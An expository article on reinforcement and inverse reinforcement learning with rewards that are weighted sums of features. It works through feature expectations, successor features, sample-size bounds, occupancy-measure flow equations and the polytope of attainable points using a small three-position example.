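# Reinforcement learning with linear rewards: feature expectations and the geometry of the objective

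## Rewards that are weighted sums of features

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to act from rewards. The agent acts in an environment over many steps, and a reward function assigns a number to each situation it reaches. The goal is to maximize the sum of these numbers. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of how someone behaves and finds a reward function that explains the behaviour. For example, an IRL method might infer from a driver's logged trips that the driver values fast roads and avoids tolls.

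Researchers in both fields very often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable quantities in each situation, such as speed or the distance to the next car. This assumption lets them describe the problem geometrically, using a space with one dimension per feature. Each complete way of behaving corresponds to a point in that space, and each reward corresponds to a direction.

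### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses a version with six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), a distribution over initial states, a discount factor and a reward function. For a car on a highway, the state could record the car's lane and the positions of nearby vehicles. The actions could be to steer towards one lane or another, and the transition probabilities would describe what the traffic does next.

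"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that still matters. The agent also observes the full state. In the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Murphy treats this as a simplification of a more general problem in which observations may reveal only part of the state.

A much smaller MDP keeps the arithmetic short. It has three positions in a row, x = 0, 1 and 2, and the agent always starts at 0. At positions 0 and 1 the agent can stay or move right; at position 2 it can only stay. Both actions always succeed, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. (Larger test problems usually add some noise. In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments, a move fails 30% of the time and sends the agent in a random direction.)

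A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In the example, there is a choice of action only at positions 0 and 1, so there are four deterministic policies. Two of them never leave position 0 and so behave identically when the agent starts there. That leaves three distinct behaviours: stay at 0 forever, move to 1 and stop there, or go straight on to 2. A random policy might move with probability 1/2 at each step.

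To compare policies one needs a single number for each. The agent collects a reward in every state it passes through, the start included, and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks the later ones:

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + γ³R(s₃) + …

The return of a policy is the expected value of this sum, averaged over the randomness in the starting state, the transitions and the policy. Discounting makes early rewards count for more and keeps the total finite even though the process never ends. If no reward exceeds 1, no return exceeds 1/(1−γ). In the three-position example γ is 1/2, so the bound is 2. Abbeel and Ng's grid uses γ = 0.99, which gives a bound of 100, because the agent may need about a hundred steps to reach a rewarding part of the grid.

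Suppose that position 1 has a reward of 1 and the other two positions have none. Staying at 0 returns 0. Moving to 1 and stopping there returns 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Moving through 1 to 2 collects the reward once and returns 1/2. Stopping at 1 is the optimal policy, the one with the highest return.

### Features and weights

So far the reward function has been an arbitrary list of numbers, one for each state. The linear model builds it from two ingredients. The first is a feature map φ, a function that turns each state into a vector of n numbers, φ₁(s) to φₙ(s). The second is a weight vector w, which holds one number for each feature. The reward is their dot product, the sum of each feature times its weight:

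R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

In Abbeel and Ng's driving example, one feature indicates whether the car has just hit another car, and a second indicates whether it is in the middle lane. The weights set how much each feature matters relative to the others. Features can depend on the action as well as the state, and Abbeel and Ng note that this causes no extra difficulty.

The word "linear" describes how the features enter the reward and places no limit on how the features depend on the state. They can be squares, thresholds, the output of a neural network or anything else that one can compute from the state. The three-position example uses two features that are curved functions of x:

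| Position x | φ₁ = x(2−x) | φ₂ = x(x−1)/2 | Reward w·φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | w₂ |

The earlier reward that peaks in the middle, with values 0, 1, 0 at positions 0, 1, 2, is not a straight-line function of x. If R = a + bx, the value at position 1 is halfway between the values at 0 and 2, so it would have to be 0, not 1. The same reward is linear in φ, with w = (1, 0).

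Changing the weights changes the task but not the environment. With w = (0, 1), only position 2 gives a reward. Stopping at 1 now returns 0, while going on to 2 returns 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2, so the best policy changes. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) use this separation to build a method for reusing old solutions. One of their examples is an animal that values food and water differently as it gets hungry or thirsty. Another is a producer with a stable production line and volatile prices, where each new price list is a new w.

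### How much a weighted sum can express

Barreto and colleagues say that the linear form "is not restrictive" because φ can be anything, so one of the features can be the reward itself, with weight 1. This is correct, and it means that the formula alone doesn't limit which rewards are possible. The limit comes when someone fixes φ before knowing the reward, as happens in IRL. The only rewards under consideration are then those that some w can produce from the chosen features. If the true reward depends on something that φ leaves out, there may be no w that produces it.

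If φ gives every state its own indicator feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, a weighted sum of the features can represent any reward that depends only on the state, because each weight is the reward of one state. *Universal Successor Features for Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this case for an agent moving among cells, where the features mark which cell the agent has reached and the i-th weight is the immediate reward for reaching cell i. Abbeel and Ng point to a similar case with one feature for every state-action pair, which can represent any reward that depends on the state and action.

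When each state has its own feature, the weight vector is as long as a table of the rewards for every state. A problem with a million states has a million weights, and behaviour observed in one part of the state space gives no direct information about the weights elsewhere.

Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment shows how coarser features reduce the number of unknowns. The grid measures 128 by 128, so a full table of rewards would have 16,384 entries. They divide it into 64 square regions and use one indicator per region, which leaves 64 unknowns but forces all 256 cells of a region to have the same reward. This is harmless in their experiment because they generated the true reward region by region, but on a real problem it would need justification. Barreto and colleagues mention another, safer reduction for rewards that are zero almost everywhere, where only the transitions with nonzero reward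 need a feature.

The three-position example is close to the uncompressed case, in which every state has its own indicator feature. On these positions, φ₁ equals the indicator for position 1 and φ₂ equals the indicator for position 2. There is no indicator for position 0, so the reward there must be 0. This doesn't limit how the reward can rank policies, because adding a constant c to the reward in every state adds c(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2c to the return of every policy. Any reward on the three positions can therefore be put in this form by subtracting its value at position 0 from all three values. The results at positions 1 and 2 are the components of w. For example, rewards of 5, 6 and 5 become 0, 1 and 0, so w = (1, 0). The features only reduce the reward from three numbers to two, but with n = 2 the geometry can be drawn on a page.

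With a linear reward, much of the difficulty lies in choosing the features. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a procedure in which the designer describes the task in ordinary language, asks repeatedly why each objective matters, and then looks for a measurable proxy for each answer. For a car journey, the reason to avoid traffic is to save time, which is measured as trip duration in seconds. The reason to drive safely is to avoid collisions, for which they suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The second proxy is looser than the first, since a driver who prevents a crash by braking hard also produces a high peak.

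### The size of the weights

Multiplying w by a positive number multiplies every reward and every return by that number, so the best policy stays the same. In the example, w = (1, 0) gives the three behaviours returns of 0, 1 and 1/2, and w = (10, 0) gives them 0, 10 and 5. Stopping at 1 has the highest return in both cases.

Multiplying w by a negative number reverses the ranking of the policies. With w = (−1, 0) the returns are 0, −1 and −1/2, and the best plan is to stay at 0. With w = (0, 0) all policies have the same return, so every policy is optimal. This is a persistent problem for IRL, because a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

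Only the direction of the weight vector w affects which policy is optimal, so Shi and Knox restrict w to length 1. This leaves n − 1 numbers to determine instead of n; with two features, for example, a single angle determines w.

The size of w does matter when bounding how far one policy falls short of another, because such a bound requires a fixed unit of reward. Abbeel and Ng fix the unit by keeping each feature between 0 and 1 and requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, so every reward lies between −1 and 1.

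The size of the weights also matters for agents that do not optimise exactly. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a player who favours better actions without always taking the best one. A parameter called the inverse temperature sets how strongly the player favours them. Dividing all the features by some number leaves the player's behaviour unchanged only if the inverse temperature is multiplied by the same number. Larger weights act like a higher inverse temperature, making the player favour better actions more strongly.

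### Where the setting came from

IRL in this form goes back to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They asked which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. For finite problems they considered tables with one entry per state, and for state spaces that may be infinite they considered weighted sums of features. With infinitely many states, a table is impossible, but an algorithm can still search over a finite list of weights. According to Shi and Knox, Ng and Russell held that linear rewards were necessary to keep the computation feasible and would generally suffice, since the features could capture any nonlinearity.

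The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to that work, suggests a car's average speed as a feature that could replace a full record of its positions. This is a good example of compression, but average speed depends on the whole trip so far, so it is a function of the state only if the state includes a running tally.

Abbeel and Ng adopted the linear form four years later. People who drive well can list what they care about, such as a safe following distance, staying clear of the curb and of pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not too many lane changes. But they cannot write down the weights, and Abbeel and Ng said this was true of themselves. They observed that people often adjust a reward function by hand until the machine behaves as desired. Their work with robots and conversations with engineers had persuaded them that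 the difficulty of specifying rewards by hand was a significant obstacle to the wider use of reinforcement learning. They add in a footnote that the true reward may be easy to name in English ("personal happiness", say) but still be of no use to an algorithm unless it is written as a function of the states.

They addressed this by having the designer choose the features but using an expert's demonstrations instead of specifying the weights by hand. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise w·φ for some unknown w, but may not succeed.

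Abbeel and Ng used 15 features for their driving simulator, five for the car's lateral position (three lanes and the two road edges) and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of them drove for two minutes in each of several styles, and the features were the same for every style. Their algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for a driver who avoids other cars and +0.234 for one who tries to hit them. They warn that their theory guarantees nothing about these particular weights, although the signs are what one would hope.

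*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* still introduces linear rewards over a known feature map as a "popular modeling assumption". The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) introduces IRL with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has only an expert's example routes to learn from. A robot that copies the expert's turns has no turn to copy at an intersection the expert never visited. If it learns instead that the expert prefers higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in none of the examples. The textbook then assumes a true reward of the form w·φ, where φ contains features of the state and action that lie between 0 and 1.

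## How a behaviour becomes a point

With a linear reward, a policy's return is the dot product of the weight vector w, which describes the task, and a vector that describes the behaviour. The behaviour vector holds n totals, one for each feature, and these are the coordinates of the policy's point.

### Separating the weights from the behaviour

Write π for a policy, s_t for the state at step t, and E for the expected value. Abbeel and Ng get from the definition of the return to the dot product in three steps:

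return of π = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

= E[ w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + … ]

= E[ w·( φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ) ]

= w·E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The first step replaces each reward with its weighted sum of features. The second moves w outside the sum over time, which is valid because the weights are the same at every step. If an animal valued food less as it ate, no single w could be moved outside the sum unless the state included its hunger and the features reflected it.

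The third step takes w outside the average. Linearity of expectation allows this, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. This holds even when the quantities depend on each other, as they do here, where each state in a run depends heavily on the one before.

The vector that remains is the policy's feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗφ(s_t) ], so that return of π = w·μ(π)

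If the features lie between 0 and 1, every component of μ(π) lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) also uses this bound.

In the three-position example, where φ₁ marks position 1, φ₂ marks position 2 and γ = 1/2, the three deterministic behaviours have these totals:

- Policy A stays at 0 and never meets either feature, so μ(A) = (0, 0).
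- Policy B is at position 1 from step 1 onwards. Its first total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so μ(B) = (1, 0).
- Policy C is at position 1 only at step 1, which contributes 1/2. It is at position 2 from step 2 onwards, which contributes 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2. So μ(C) = (1/2, 1/2).

The weights appear nowhere in this calculation. Once μ is known for a policy, its return under any reward in the class takes n multiplications and a sum:

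| Policy | μ(π) | Return, w = (1, 0) | Return, w = (0, 1) | Return, w = (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/2 |

Each component of μ is the return the policy would have if that one feature were the whole reward. Any program that evaluates policies can therefore compute μ by running n times, once per feature. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, apply this in reverse by using the rewards of several training tasks as the features, so that the feature totals are ordinary values that a standard algorithm can learn.

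The first driving style that Abbeel and Ng demonstrated is a realistic example. The driver avoids collisions and prefers the right lane. The driver's estimated vector has 0 for collisions, 0.13 for the left lane, 0.20 for the middle lane, 0.60 for the right lane and 0.07 for driving off the road on the right. The lane and off-road entries add up to 1, so they can be read as shares of the driving time.

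### Computing the totals with a model

Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can compute μ without simulating a single run. Let ψ(s) be the expected discounted feature totals when the policy starts from state s. The total from s is whatever s itself contributes, plus the discounted total from the next state s′:

ψ(s) = φ(s) + γ E[ψ(s′)]

This has the same form as the Bellman equation, the standard recursive equation for the value of a state, with a vector of features in place of a single reward. Each state has one such equation, and together they form a linear system with exactly one solution. Averaging ψ over the starting states gives μ(π).

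As an example, take a policy that always moves from position 0 to 1, and then at each step stays at 1 with probability 2/3 or moves on to 2 with probability 1/3. Working backwards from the last position:

- ψ(2) = (0, 1) + ½ψ(2), so ψ(2) = (0, 2).
- ψ(1) = (1, 0) + ½[⅔ψ(1) + ⅓ψ(2)], so ψ(1) = (3/2, 1/2).
- ψ(0) = (0, 0) + ½ψ(1) = (3/4, 1/4).

The agent starts at 0, so the policy's point is (3/4, 1/4).

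The idea behind ψ is older than inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that a learner should treat two states as similar when similar states follow them. His successor representation describes each state by how often the agent is expected to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits discounted. This is the special case of ψ in which each state has its own indicator feature. In a 2016 paper, Barreto and colleagues extended the representation to arbitrary features and named the result successor features. They acknowledge that the decomposition had appeared before under other names, and they cite Ng and Russell's work on IRL as closely related.

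The recursive equation also leads to a learning method for agents that have no model. After each observed step from s to s′, the agent moves its estimate of ψ(s) a small way towards φ(s) + γψ(s′). This is temporal-difference learning, which Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe for the successor representation. The only change from the usual version for rewards is that the error is a vector. (Conventions differ slightly: Carvalho and colleagues leave the current state out of the count.)

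Barreto and colleagues compute the totals for each state and action, so an agent can use them to choose actions. Suppose the agent has evaluated only policy C and then learns that w = (1, 0). At position 1, moving on as C does gives totals of (1, 1), which are worth 1. Staying for one extra step and then following C gives (1, 0) + ½(1, 1) = (3/2, 1/2), which is worth 3/2, so staying is better. At position 0, moving at once is worth 1/2, and waiting a step is worth only 1/4. If the agent picks the better action at each position, it moves to 1 and stays there. This is policy B, which is the best policy for these weights, even though the agent had never evaluated it.

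An agent with several stored policies compares the value of each action under all of them and takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement and prove that, when the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one. They tested it in a simulated building with four rooms, where the agent collected objects of three classes on the way to a goal. The rewards for the classes changed every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks. The average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which did about twice as well as learning each task with ordinary Q-learning. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from re-evaluating policies quickly and how much from combining them, but both depend on keeping the weights separate from the totals.

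The same separation helps when the weights are unknown. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, first train a neural network on several tasks, so that it learns features and their discounted totals. These give good initial estimates for a new demonstrator, so the method mainly has to find a new w. It inferred rewards accurately from fewer than 100 demonstrations. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, adjust the policy directly to bring its totals closer to the expert's, without inferring a reward.

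This analysis applies only to rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) cites this limit as a reason to use forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021. These representations are based on the successor measure, the expected discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state and action. Because the measure covers every state, it gives the return for any reward that depends on the state. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such methods need no separate procedure for learning features.

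A full table of visits is far too large for most problems, so two neural networks approximate it. The first takes a state-action pair and a policy and outputs a vector F of d numbers. The second takes a state the agent might visit and outputs a vector B, also of d numbers. The dot product of F and B approximates how often the agent visits that state.

This is the linear setting again, with B in place of φ. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes F as successor features, meaning a prediction of the discounted totals of B. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), each task vector's reward is a weighted sum of the components of B. Learned features can suit the environment better than hand-picked ones, but there are still only d of them, and the method can only approximate a reward outside their span. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026)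 traces this line of work through successor features to Dayan.

### Estimating the totals from recordings

An observer who wants the expert's point μE usually has no access to the expert's policy. What the observer has is m recorded runs, or trajectories. The natural estimate is to add up the discounted features along each run and average the results:

estimate of μE = (1/m) × the sum over the m runs of [ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

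When the features depend only on the state, the recordings don't even need to include the expert's actions.

Real recordings end, so the estimate leaves out everything after the last recorded state. If each recording has H states, the missing part of any feature total is at most γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ/(1−γ). Abbeel and Ng choose H so that this is no larger than a tolerance ε, which requires H ≥ log(ε(1−γ))/log γ. For γ = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, five states are enough. A five-state recording of policy B gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.9375 instead of 1, an error of 0.0625, which equals the bound. With γ = 0.99, the same tolerance requires 688 states.

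The remaining error comes from chance, because the recorded runs may not be typical. Abbeel and Ng bound it with Hoeffding's inequality, which states that if m independent numbers lie between 0 and 1 and have the same expected value, the probability that their average differs from that value by more than τ is at most 2exp(−2mτ²).

1. One run's total for one feature lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Multiplying it by (1−γ) puts it between 0 and 1, so the inequality applies.
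2. There are n features, and the probability that at least one of them is off by more than τ is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2n·exp(−2mτ²).
3. The goal is for the estimated point to lie within ε/2 of the true one in ordinary straight-line distance. That distance is at most √n times the largest error in any one coordinate, so it is enough for every coordinate to be within ε/(2√n). After the rescaling in step 1, this means τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√n).
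4. Substituting this τ gives a failure probability of at most 2n·exp(−m(1−γ)²ε²/(2n)). Setting this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ 2n/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2n/δ)

where log is the natural logarithm. The target is ε/2 because Abbeel and Ng reserve the other half of the tolerance for their algorithm, which matches the estimated point only approximately.

In the three-position example, n = 2 and γ = 1/2. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1,600 × log 80, or about 7,000 trajectories. With that many, the estimated point is within 0.05 of the true one with probability at least 95%, ignoring truncation error.

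The number of states does not appear in the formula. Each run yields n totals, however many states the environment has, and only those totals need to be accurate. But an observer who wants to copy the expert's action in every state must see the expert in nearly every state. In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, a method that copied actions this way needed far more trajectories than theirs. Their advantage depends on having few features. With one indicator per state, n equals the number of states, so the formula's value grows with the number of states.

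The number of trajectories the formula gives is always enough, but it can be far more than necessary because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the totals, not how much they vary in practice. If the expert in the example always follows B, every run is identical and one is enough. If the expert flips a fair coin at the start of each run to choose between B and C, about 200 trajectories are needed for the same accuracy, according to a standard normal approximation. For the 64 features of the grid, with γ = 0.99 and an error tolerance that is the same fraction of the largest possible return, the formula gives about 400,000 trajectories, whereas Abbeel and Ng came close to the expert's performance with only a few.

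The proof also assumes independent runs. In the driving experiment there was only one run per style, so this guarantee doesn't cover those estimates.

### Different behaviours with the same point

The expert who flips a fair coin between B and C follows a mixed policy, one that makes a single random draw at the start and then sticks to the result. By linearity of expectation, its point is the average of μ(B) and μ(C), which is (3/4, 1/4). (Mixtures like this fill in the space between the points of other policies.) The policy that stays at position 1 with probability 2/3 at each step has the same point, as calculated above. The two therefore have the same return for every w, but they behave quite differently:

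| | One coin flip between B and C | Stay at 1 with probability 2/3 at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Point μ | (3/4, 1/4) | (3/4, 1/4) |
| Average return, w = (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Variance of the return | 0.0625 | 0.0375 |
| Chance of the lowest return, 1/2 | 50% | 33% |
| Chance of being at position 1 at step 10 | 50% | 2.6% |

Under the coin flip, half the runs stay at position 1 forever, while almost every run under the other policy ends up at position 2.

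The probability of 2/3 comes from a general method. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Zahavy and colleagues cite a theorem by Syed, Bowling and Schapire that turns any mixed policy into one that randomises at every step, choosing each action in a state with probability equal to its share of the discounted visits to that state. At position 1, B always stays and makes a discounted total of 1 visit, while C always moves and makes 1/2. Choosing between B and C with a fair coin halves both numbers, to 1/2 for staying and 1/4 for moving, so the probability of staying is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3.

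This recipe preserves the whole occupancy measure as well as the two feature totals. Adding features therefore cannot distinguish the two policies, even if every state-action pair has its own feature. The policies are equally good for someone who cares only about the expected sum of a reward on states and actions, but someone who cares about risk, for example, may prefer one to the other.

In a more extreme example, two agents share the point (1/2, 0) but have different worst-case returns. The first flips a fair coin to choose between A and B. The second waits at position 0 for exactly one step, then moves to 1 and stays there, so its state must include the time as well as its position. With w = (1, 0), the second agent always gets a return of 1/2, but the first gets nothing half the time.

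The totals also leave out when things happen. The agent that waits a step arrives at position 1 late and stays forever, while policy C arrives early and leaves at once, yet both have a first total of 1/2. Carvalho and colleagues make the same point about the successor representation, which keeps only the accumulated sums of individual transitions. A change in the environment can therefore make the totals useless. If something blocked the way from 1 to 2, an agent following C would get stuck at position 1 and its point would change from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0). The old vector isn't enough to calculate the new one, whereas someone with the transition probabilities could change one entry and recalculate.

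Timing matters most when a reward is available only once, such as food that disappears when the agent eats it. *A First-occupancy Representation For Reinforcement Learning* argues that the useful quantity in such cases is how soon the agent first reaches a state, not how long it spends there. Suppose position 1 gives a reward of 1 only on the first visit. B and C both arrive at step 1, so both have a return of 1/2, but the first feature total is 1 for B and 1/2 for C. B's total doesn't match its return because the reward now depends on past visits, which the position alone doesn't record. If the state also records whether the agent has already been to position 1, "first visit to position 1" becomes an ordinary feature. Its total is 1/2 for both policies, so w·μ again equals the return.

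## The shape of the set of attainable points

The attainable set consists of every point that some policy or mixed policy achieves. In the three-position example, policies A, B and C achieve (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2), and a fair coin toss between B and C achieves (3/4, 1/4). With finitely many states and actions, the attainable set is a convex polytope, which is the set of all weighted averages of some finite list of points. This is usually a polygon without dents in two dimensions and a solid with flat sides, such as a cube, in three.

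### Mixing policies

Suppose an agent chooses π₁ with probability λ and π₂ with probability 1−λ at the start, then follows the chosen policy throughout. Abbeel and Ng note that the feature expectation vector of this mixture is λμ(π₁) + (1−λ)μ(π₂). As λ goes from 0 to 1, this point moves in a straight line from μ(π₂) to μ(π₁). The attainable set therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, so it is convex.

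The attainable points of a finite problem form a convex polytope. The problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and mixtures of them produce all the weighted averages of their points, which make up the polytope. No other policy has a point outside it, even one that randomises at every step or remembers its past. If one did, its point would lie further out than the whole polytope in some direction w, and with w as the weights, the policy would have a higher return than every deterministic policy. This is impossible because, by a classical theorem, every reward has a deterministic optimal policy.

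In the example, the polytope is a triangle. Its longest side runs from A at (0, 0) to B at (1, 0). The two shorter sides meet at C at (1/2, 1/2) and form a right angle there.

### Flow equations

The same set also has a description in terms of equations, which computers can work with directly. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, start from a policy's occupancy measure, the discounted visit counts x(s, a) for each state and action. Write α(s) for the probability of starting in s and P(s | s′, a′) for the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. For every state s,

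Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′), with every x(s, a) ≥ 0

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs s′, a′. The left side is the total of the discounted visits to s. The right side counts the same visits by where they come from: either the agent starts in s or it arrives from some s′. An arrival happens one step later, so it counts for γ times as much.

The example has five unknowns and three equations:

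- x(0, stay) + x(0, move) = 1 + ½x(0, stay)
- x(1, stay) + x(1, move) = ½x(0, move) + ½x(1, stay)
- x(2, stay) = ½x(1, move) + ½x(2, stay)

Adding them up shows that the five unknowns always total 2, which is 1/(1−γ). (Many papers multiply everything by 1−γ so that the total is 1.)

Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies these equations, and Syed and colleagues prove the converse, that every non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy. The occupancy measures therefore form a convex polytope, which is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |S||A| unknowns, and the |S| equations leave at most |S|(|A|−1) dimensions. In the example, five unknowns and three equations leave two dimensions. Each feature total is a weighted sum of the visits, μᵢ = Σ φᵢ(s) x(s, a). The map from occupancy measures to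 feature totals is linear, so it preserves weighted averages, and the attainable feature totals also form a polytope.

Solving the example's equations for μ gives x(1, move) = μ₂, x(1, stay) = μ₁ − μ₂ and x(0, stay) = 2(1 − μ₁ − μ₂). None of these can be negative, and each condition produces one side of the triangle:

| Side | Condition | What the agent never does on this side |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | μ₂ ≥ 0 | move on from position 1 |
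| A to C | μ₁ ≥ μ₂ | stay at position 1 |
| B to C | μ₁ + μ₂ ≤ 1 | wait at position 0 |

Since the return is Σ R(s, a) x(s, a), finding the best policy means maximising a linear function over a polytope. This is a linear program, which general-purpose software can solve. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, trace the idea to work by Manne, De Ghellinck and d'Epenoux between 1960 and 1963.

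Every linear program has a second linear program, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual assigns a number v(s) to each state and minimises the average of v over the starting states, subject to v(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every action. With w = (1, 0), staying at position 1 requires v(1) ≥ 1 + ½v(1), so v(1) is at least 2. Moving from 0 requires v(0) ≥ ½v(1), so v(0) is at least 1. The smallest possible v(0) is 1, which equals the return of B, so B is optimal, and we can conclude this without comparing B with any other policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this pairing for IRL, where a reward explains an expert's behaviour exactly when some v brings the two programs to the same value.

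### From visits back to a policy

Given an occupancy measure, the policy behind it takes each action in proportion to its share of the visits:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a′), where the sum is over the actions a′

In a state with no visits, π can choose actions in any way. Replacing x(s, a) in the flow equations with π(a | s) times the total visits to s leaves one equation per state, and this system has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. The visits made by π also satisfy these equations, so they must equal the original x.

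The flow equations are linear, so an average of occupancy measures also satisfies them. The rule can therefore also replace a mixed policy with a single stationary one, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Syed and colleagues prefer stationary policies because they are simpler to describe and a more natural prescription for behaviour. The conversion requires the occupancy measures of all the component policies, so someone who can only run the policies and record their feature totals can't do it.

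Suppose an agent chooses A, B or C with probability 1/3 each. Its point is the average of the corners, (1/2, 1/6). At position 0, A makes 2 discounted visits and always stays, while B and C make 1 visit each and always move. The agent therefore stays on half of its discounted visits to position 0, so the stationary replacement stays there with probability 1/2, even though the mixed policy picks A only a third of the time. At position 1, the replacement stays with probability 2/3, as in the coin toss between B and C, because A never reaches position 1.

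### Corners and deterministic policies

A corner of a polytope is a point that is not a weighted average of other points in it. Every corner of the occupancy polytope comes from a deterministic policy, which we can prove by counting. At a corner of a linear program's feasible set, there are at most as many nonzero unknowns as equations involving them. Here there is one such equation for each state the policy visits, because both sides are 0 for the other states. Each visited state has at least one action with a nonzero count, so each must have exactly one.

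Every corner of the attainable set corresponds to some deterministic policy, because the map to feature totals can remove corners but cannot create new ones. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove this in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* for discounted problems with several objectives, where the objectives are mathematically equivalent to features.

The point of a deterministic policy need not be a corner. If we drop φ₂ from the example, the points of A, B and C become 0, 1 and 1/2, and the attainable set is the segment from 0 to 1. C is still deterministic, but its point is no longer a corner, and no nonzero weight on the remaining feature makes it optimal. With a single feature, the set has at most two corners, however many policies there are.

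Zahavy and colleagues write that the polytope has |A|^|S| corners, a figure that often appears in the literature. This is the number of deterministic policies, so it is only an upper bound on the number of corners. The example has four deterministic policies but three corners, because the two policies that never leave position 0 share a point. For Abbeel and Ng's grid, with four actions and 16,384 cells, the bound has almost 10,000 digits. Even if the true number is far smaller, listing every corner isn't feasible, so practical algorithms look for them one at a time.

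For almost all transition probabilities and rewards, the policies at neighbouring corners differ in the action they take in only one state. Li and colleagues' algorithm uses this to move between corners. It solves a single ordinary decision problem to find a first corner, then tries changing the action in one state at a time to find its neighbours. It searches only for the Pareto front, the points where no feature total can increase without another decreasing. In the example, this is the side from B to C, and the policies at B and C differ only at position 1.

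### Size, and how many policies a mixture needs

When every feature lies between 0 and 1, two attainable points differ by at most 1/(1−γ) in each of n coordinates, so the distance between them is at most

√(n × 1/(1−γ)²) = √n/(1−γ)

The diameter of a set is the largest distance between two of its points. In the example, the upper bound on the diameter is 2√2, or about 2.83, while the actual diameter is 1, the length of the side from A to B.

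The bound is loose because it allows for one policy with the highest possible total on every feature and another with zero on all of them, but features often exclude each other. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, each cell belongs to exactly one of 64 regions, so the 64 feature totals add up to 1/(1−γ) = 100. Two attainable points can therefore be at most 100√2 (about 141) apart, whereas the general bound gives 800.

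Carathéodory's theorem states that any weighted average of points in n dimensions is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of those points. A mixture of at most n + 1 deterministic policies can therefore reach any attainable point. Abbeel and Ng use this in a version of their method that returns a list of policies for a person to inspect. However long the list is, the person needs to inspect only n + 1 policies, which is 16 for the driving simulator's 15 features.

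Points on the boundary need fewer policies. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, observe that a point on a d-dimensional face needs at most d + 1 policies, so n policies are enough for any point on the boundary. In the triangle, a point on a side needs two policies and a point inside needs all three. The weights for (μ₁, μ₂) are 1 − μ₁ − μ₂ on A, μ₁ − μ₂ on B and 2μ₂ on C. For (1/2, 1/6), each weight is 1/3, as before.

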